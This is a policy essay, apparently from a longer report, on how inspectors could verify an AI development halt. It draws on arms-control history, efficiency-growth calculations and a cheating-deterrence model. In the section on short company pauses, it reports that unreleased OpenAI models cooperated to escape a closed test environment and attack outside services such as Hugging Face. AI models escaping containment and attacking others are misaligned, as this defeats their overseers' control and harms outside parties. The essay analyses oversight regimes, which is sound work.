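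The final treaty was still the most intrusive the two countries had signed. They exchanged data on every base, inspectors watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles, and each side stationed monitors outside one of the other's plants. The United States wanted to monitor the Soviet plant at Votkinsk because it made a missile stage almost identical to one used in a banned missile. The Soviet Union had no comparable reason to monitor an American plant but insisted on equal treatment, so the two sides chose one in Magna, Utah. If the United States wanted inspectors at a Chinese data center it found suspicious, it should expect to host Chinese inspectors at an American one, even if China had no reason to suspect it.

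### The germ weapons protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations of relevant facilities, routine visits to them, and short-notice investigations of suspected violations. Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* describes a "golden rule" of such talks that a country must accept at home any inspection it wants to carry out abroad. The United States would therefore have had to open its own plants to inspectors if it wanted to inspect those in Russia and Iran.

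On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained why in a speech reproduced in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that their number and locations kept changing. Most routine visits would go to countries with a lot of biotechnology, which he considered the least likely to be cheating. He said the visits could harm innocent companies and had almost no chance of finding anything useful at a guilty one.

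The drug industry worried that inspections would expose its secrets. A plant's total capacity, for example, can reveal how large a market the company expects. The industry's main American association accepted declarations and investigations of suspected violations but opposed routine visits. Companies had become warier of foreign inspectors after the State Department mishandled a Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994. The industry's demands for limits on access helped weaken the proposed inspections, which gave officials more reason to call the protocol ineffective.

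The government also had its own secrets. Mahley said the United States had the largest biodefense program of any country in the talks and therefore the most to lose. That September, American journalists revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to find out whether terrorists or a hostile state could do the same. The project was meant to be defensive, but a foreign inspector might have doubted that.

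*International Criminal Law and Sanctions to Reinforce the BWC*, a December 2001 editorial, reversed the American argument. If the United States feared that even these light inspections would expose its biodefense work, a country making weapons would have to fear them too. This is a good argument about declared sites, but it is weaker for a cheat who works somewhere else, which was Mahley's point.

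Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the talks that didn't support the protocol. An official who had coordinated Bill Clinton's biological weapons policy told them the Clinton administration would have "embraced" it. So American openness didn't make the refusal inevitable, and a different president might have accepted the same risks.

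Large AI data centers are much easier to list than laboratories, since there are far fewer of them. But if inspectors also have to cover every site that could hold 100 chips, Mahley's objection applies again.

### How an agreement looks from Beijing

China has long suspected that verification can serve as cover for spying. When it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, it declared that it opposed any country abusing verification rights, including through espionage or human intelligence, to infringe China's sovereignty. Three years earlier, the United States had accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none, but the United States refused to apologise. China doesn't object to all foreign inspectors, however, and has accepted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons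 Convention.

In 2026 China's public complaints were mostly about the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown but also asked the United States not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. The state-owned China Daily said that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were supporting a slowdown as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Chinese experts in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) say that Americans who want to slow down and those who don't both want to contain China.

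China's minister of state security, whose ministry is responsible for catching spies, made a related complaint in a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. He wrote that some countries use national security as an excuse to deny others advanced technology, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian report.

This complaint has some merit. If a halt began while Chinese companies were six or seven months behind, it would preserve that gap, and the United States would still have many more chips for running existing models. The MIRI agreement partly meets the objection because members could normally buy AI chips from each other, but Amodei's proposal to combine a slowdown with tighter export controls does not. In the germ weapons talks, some countries similarly wanted an end to export controls in return for inspections. The United States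 called any weakening of those controls "flatly unacceptable."

Chinese officials don't dismiss the danger. On the day the China Daily editorial appeared, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework warning that AI was tending toward "recursive self-improvement". The editorial said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) reports Chinese experts arguing that the winner of a race couldn't escape the risks. These articles appeared in state media and discuss a slowdown rather than its verification, so they reveal little about which inspections China would accept.

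### What might even out the burden?

Equal inspection quotas would ease the legal burden on the United States. If it had five times as many large data centers as China and inspectors spread 24 visits in proportion, 20 would be in the United States. An equal quota would give each country 12, so American officials would need fewer warrants. A quota would also limit how much China has to reveal, but the Americans would probably still learn more from each visit than the Chinese would.

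A better answer to unequal disclosure is jointly built equipment that reports only whether a data center is complying. In the scheme War on the Rocks describes, national laws would require companies to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A jointly run office would receive narrow reports from them and ask for access only if something looked wrong. The scheme could also reduce the number of searches, but it wouldn't help find undeclared sites.

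Lighter access to sensitive sites addresses the legal burden and protects secrets in both countries. It can also give a cheat somewhere to hide, and a government that defines military secrets broadly could claim it for more buildings. Mahley warned in 2001 that a company using its right to conceal things might also look guilty. Trial inspections could show how much access companies can safely give. After the protocol collapsed, the Washington research institute CSIS asked more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan such trials for drug and biotechnology plants. AI companies could test inspections without waiting for a treaty.

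Asylum is meant to address the third difference, the danger to informants. Scher and Thiergart propose guaranteeing it, along with reporting channels that work under heavy state surveillance and interviews in neutral places. They think governments could set these up within a year. But informants' relatives would still be in danger if they stayed behind, so the offer should cover them too, and they would have to leave before the informant spoke. Asylum also gives people a reason to lie. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, codenamed Curveball, falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories, and the United States cited his claim in its case for invading. China might also see the offer as an attempt to lure away its best AI researchers.

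### Countries without a seat

American and Soviet missiles were based in other countries, so the 1987 treaty needed separate agreements with those countries before inspectors could enter. The five European countries that hosted American missiles had no vote in the negotiations, but Bohlen and colleagues write that these countries had more say over inspections on their own territory.

West Germany also had 72 shorter-range missiles of its own, with American warheads. The United States maintained that its bilateral treaty with the Soviet Union couldn't cover a third country's weapons. Under pressure from Moscow and from public opinion at home, Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap the missiles anyway to make the treaty possible.

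Countries that host AI chips could be in a similar position. American companies and the Emirati firm G42 are building a very large data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Under the MIRI agreement, American and Chinese inspectors would monitor it, but the United Arab Emirates would have no seat on the two-member council that controls the monitoring. The site would hold an American company's trade secrets, but American law wouldn't protect it from an Emirati search. An employee who wanted to report a violation would be subject to Emirati law and would face the risks that informants face in a closed state.

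A host agreement could settle which buildings inspectors may enter, who accompanies them and who pays for damage. It shouldn't let the host veto a visit, because a suspected violator could then block its own inspection. Any of the 56 countries negotiating the draft germ weapons protocol could block its adoption, which is the opposite extreme from MIRI's council.

Smaller countries could also supply some of the inspectors. Scher notes that who carries out verification affects both its security risks and its chances of being politically accepted. American and Chinese companies would probably both worry less about a Brazilian inspector than about one from the other country. But the two governments would probably still want their own people there, because each would suspect the other of bribing or threatening the Brazilians.

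## How do the length and scope of a halt change what must be watched?

Because training methods keep improving, a chip or FLOP limit that seems safe in the first month of a halt may be too loose by the fifth year. The amount of monitoring needed also depends on what the halt covers, because AI models that companies already run may soon be able to do AI research.

### How a fixed limit erodes

Suppose N chips need six months to train a model with some dangerous ability, and better methods cut the necessary computation by a factor of g every year. After t years, a smaller cluster can do the same job in the same time:

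chips needed after t years = N ÷ gᵗ

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after ln N ÷ ln g years one chip can do what took N chips at the start. For the 16 chips that the MIRI agreement exempts, that takes about 2.5 years if g is 3 and about 1.5 years if g is 6. If g is 3, governments would have to lower the exemption to about five chips after one year and to one chip after about 2.5 years to keep it as strict as it was on the first day.

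Limits on FLOP weaken in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten list outright bans that start at thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If g is 3, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in just over six years. By then, a government that had chosen the highest threshold would need the lowest one to ban the same model.

Hidden clusters also become harder to find. Satellites can find a cluster of about 10,000 chips if nobody hides it. The table shows how many chips could later do the work of those 10,000.

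| g | After 6 months | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 | 9,500 | 5,800 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 5,800 | 41 | Less than 1 |
| 6 | 4,100 | About 1 | Less than 1 |
| 60 | 1,300 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

The smallest numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because a large model doesn't fit in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, and nobody knows whether methods could keep improving at today's rate for 20 years. But even at the modest rate of 3, dangerous clusters would be far too small for satellites to find by the end of a five-year pause.

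### How fast do methods improve?

Estimates of g vary a lot, partly because they measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a study of the first, general stage of training in 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The study found that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7, with an uncertainty range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2 to 6.

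Other estimates measure the cost of running a finished model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year for open models, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. This is better evidence of what people can run on a few exempt chips than of what they can train on them.

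Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. At 60, one chip could do the work of 16 after about eight months. The range is hard to narrow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of computation at different times and finds yearly gains of anywhere from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale.

Some evidence also suggests that small clusters benefit less than the formula implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. If this is right, a cap on training would itself slow the measured progress, because developers couldn't scale up to the sizes at which new methods help most. But the result relies on extrapolation, so exempting small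 clusters for decades because of it would be risky.

A g of 3 is a reasonable planning assumption, but governments that rely on it could be wrong by years about when the exemption stops being safe.

### Research limits and better chips

Restrictions on research would lower g. If they cut research effort to a tenth, the upper end of Scher's guess for a ban, and progress fell in proportion, g would drop from 3 to about 1.12, and one chip would need 25 years to match 16 chips. But the remaining researchers would probably work on the best ideas first, so progress might fall by less. If it fell only with the square root of effort, one chip would need about eight years.

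Barnett rates weaknesses in chip monitoring as reversible but continued progress in methods as almost impossible to reverse. That is a reason for governments to limit research early, even if the sensors aren't ready.

Better chips make it cheaper to own a cluster of any given size, though they don't raise a limit that counts H100-equivalents. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Combined with a g of 3, this would cut the cost of a given ability by a factor of almost four each year. Equipment that could do what 16 H100s did in 2025, when they cost about $500,000, would cost about $17,000 two and a half years later. Many more people could afford it, and governments would have to watch them too. The MIRI agreement could prevent some of this, because its council can limit how many new chips factories make.

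### Three lengths of halt

| | Months, at a few companies | Plan A, about five years | MIRI, potentially decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under observation** | The companies' staff and computers | Chip owners, research data centers and the people who work in them | Owners of more than 16 chips, chip factories, AI researchers, and later perhaps owners of smaller clusters |
| **Instruments** | Resident evaluators, records of training runs | Declarations, audits, public logs | Registers, inspections, interviews, intelligence |
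| **Improvement in methods** | 1.7 times in six months, if g is 3 | 243 times, if g stays at 3 | 9 times in 20 years, if research runs at a tenth of its pace |
| **What ends it** | The companies' own decision | A planned restart | A judgment that superintelligence can be built safely |

### A few companies for a few months

AI companies tried the shortest kind of halt in 2026. In July, several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment and attack outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Institute for Progress. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, after further incidents, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as inference that involves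 tool use, the Associated Press reported.

OpenAI itself decided what to stop and when to resume. Outsiders would have more information if evaluators worked inside the company. Anthropic committed in September to giving evaluators the employee-like access that Amodei had proposed, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

Evaluators with that access could check a two-week pause fairly easily. A large training run occupies thousands of chips, so it should appear in the company's list of jobs, and the evaluators could ask the engineers about anything odd. Their access would be extensive but limited to that one company. Methods would hardly improve in two weeks, so nobody would need to look for small clusters or keep a register of researchers.

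This arrangement can't show that a competitor has stopped, but the Institute for Progress thinks governments may already be able to enforce limits at home without new technology, by threatening companies with legal action.

### A limit on automated research

The Institute for Progress, a think tank where Fist and Khan work, proposes limiting only automated AI research. An American government agency would work with companies and outside experts to decide in advance when this research becomes too dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would consider encouraging it to move chips and staff to serving customers, making models safer or strengthening society's defenses. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

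*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers one possible threshold, meant to be compatible with the rules of three leading AI companies. It would apply when a model causes AI progress to be at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. The trend has to come from a fixed period, because otherwise steady acceleration would keep raising it and a company might never cross the threshold.

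The drawback is that the government might learn too late that the threshold had been crossed. At five times the normal speed, a company makes 15 months of progress in three, so much of what the government feared might already have happened. It would need earlier signs, and the Institute for Progress asks companies to publish several that could help, including how much computing power they use for AI-designed experiments and how often people review the AI's work.

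The narrowest limit on AI would affect only a few companies, but it may require the closest look at what they are doing, because inspectors would have to know the purpose of a computation. By optimistic counts, only about 50 people worldwide work on the technology for such checks. The Institute for Progress warns that without better tools, pacing AI "could become a euphemism for pausing it."

### When running a model becomes research

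A halt on training can leave inference unmonitored as long as people have to do the research. Once a model can do the research, its owner can use inference to look for better methods without training anything large.

The 16 exempt chips can hold a large open model, and at the speed Cankaya and colleagues assume, they could produce about 32,000 tokens a second. If an AI system doing research works at 50 tokens a second, an invented figure, those chips could run 640 such systems at once. The systems' need for chips to run experiments would slow their research, but many useful experiments are small.

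The evidence that models can do this kind of work is growing, though much of it comes from the companies themselves. The Institute for Progress reviewed it in August 2026:

- Anthropic's models significantly outperformed people given the same time on a task that involved speeding up AI training.
- On an open problem in AI safety, they improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days.
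- The research organization METR forecast that AI would do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected full automation by 2028.

Two people are a very small comparison group, and a problem with a measurable score is easier to automate than deciding which problem to work on. It is also unclear whether automation has made AI improve faster. Anthropic's tests suggested that progress sped up with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August. Full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress.

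Barnett sees two ways to monitor inference, if that were needed. Inspectors could look for forbidden uses, such as AI research, or confirm that chips run only approved models that aren't dangerous.

Checking for forbidden uses would be very intrusive. An online shop might ask a chatbot to write code that trains a small model to sort its emails, and someone looking for a better training method might ask for nearly the same code. Re-running an answer, or proving mathematically which model wrote it, doesn't show what the answer was for. Someone would have to read the conversation, or have another AI read it, which would put ordinary customers under observation.

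Enforcing a list of approved models reveals much less, because an inspector only needs to know which model is running. But companies would have to offer useful models that can't do AI research, and customers pay for programming skills that AI research also requires.

Scher and colleagues want a halt to begin before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. Starting early would also better protect privacy, since inspectors could avoid monitoring people's conversations with AI. If governments wait until such models are widely available, even a short halt might require them to monitor inference.

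### Does Plan A have time?

Plan A's pause has to last about five years, and an economist's model suggests that the pause would get harder to maintain each year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

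Now suppose both countries stop, but their stock of chips keeps growing. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to overtake the leader, and the leader has that long to notice and respond. If the follower starts after a year, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months. After two years it needs 5.7 months, less than half the original time, even though the gap between the countries' models hasn't changed.

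In Gan's example, a country values compliance by both sides at 2.5, cheating successfully at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32%. If inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and w is the number of months available, deterrence requires:

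m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

In the example, each country loses 27 × m to monitoring, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. So m can't exceed about 0.056, and the agreement works only while the available time, w, is at least 6.9 months. It falls below that after 18.9 months. The monitoring needed doubles in the first two years, so inspectors would have to become more intrusive, more numerous or better equipped to maintain the same deterrence.

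| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Two months needed to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |

None of these versions lasts the 60 months Plan A needs, but the example covers only a 36-month pause, so it can't directly show how a longer one would end. Gan concludes that whether Plan A runs out of time would depend on cheaper monitoring, faster responses and shared safety research.

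The months themselves mean little because Gan chose the values for illustration. The standard for success is also low, since a country that cheated would have only a 32% chance of getting caught. Catching nine cheats in ten would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example would pay for even on the first day.

In other ways the model may be too pessimistic. It counts the follower as the winner once it passes the leader's paused models, but in one of Gan's simulations the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first. The model also gives the secret project more computing power every month, which assumes that the government can send new chips wherever it likes, whereas Plan A would track them. The follower's own research is equivalent to using about 1.7% of the leader's chips, slightly above the 0.1% to 1.4%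 of the world's computing power that Plan A estimates China could hide. A hidden project of about that size is plausible, but one that doubles every six months is much less plausible if inspectors are watching the chip factories.

If the follower's computing power stopped growing, its catch-up time in Gan's model would stop shrinking. Tracking new chips, which hardly affects the general public, would therefore give inspectors more time to find a violation. But a hidden project could still benefit from better methods, especially since under Plan A most research would be published.

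Monitoring would also have to continue after the restart. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a company that resumes with more chips passes the later milestones faster than it would have before the pause, so inspectors may be needed most in the first months after a pause ends.

### A halt of decades

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the AI Futures Project's two objections to a very long halt. The halt would probably collapse within a few years or decades, and the race would then resume, perhaps between governments on worse terms. A longer halt would also give a secret project more chance to succeed. But in a discussion of the plan, someone from the AI Futures Project called a long halt a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A."

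A reader in the same discussion objected that Plan A lets researchers share ideas freely, so someone could find a method that needs very little hardware. The reply was that the plan does try to slow progress in methods, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method. Either could then secretly use it on a few chips, so keeping it from the public wouldn't make the two governments trust each other.

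MIRI proposes restricting the research itself, which means watching people for as long as the halt lasts. Over 20 years, many researchers on the original list would retire and students would replace them. Interviewers would have to decide which students to add, even though few would have worked on frontier AI after years of a research ban. The list could shrink to a few specialists or grow to include anyone who studies a neighbouring subject.

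The number of chip owners to watch could also rise or fall. Suppose factories stopped making AI chips and half of the existing ones failed every five years, a rate made up for illustration. After 20 years, one in 16 would still work. If limits slowed research to a tenth of its current pace, methods would be nine times better by then, so the surviving chips together could do a little over half of what all the chips could do at the start. Inspectors might still have to look for smaller clusters, but there would be fewer chips to find. Without the research limits, better methods would outweigh the loss of chips within the first year. If factories kept making chips for general sale, governments would have more owners to watch each year and less time to catch a violation.
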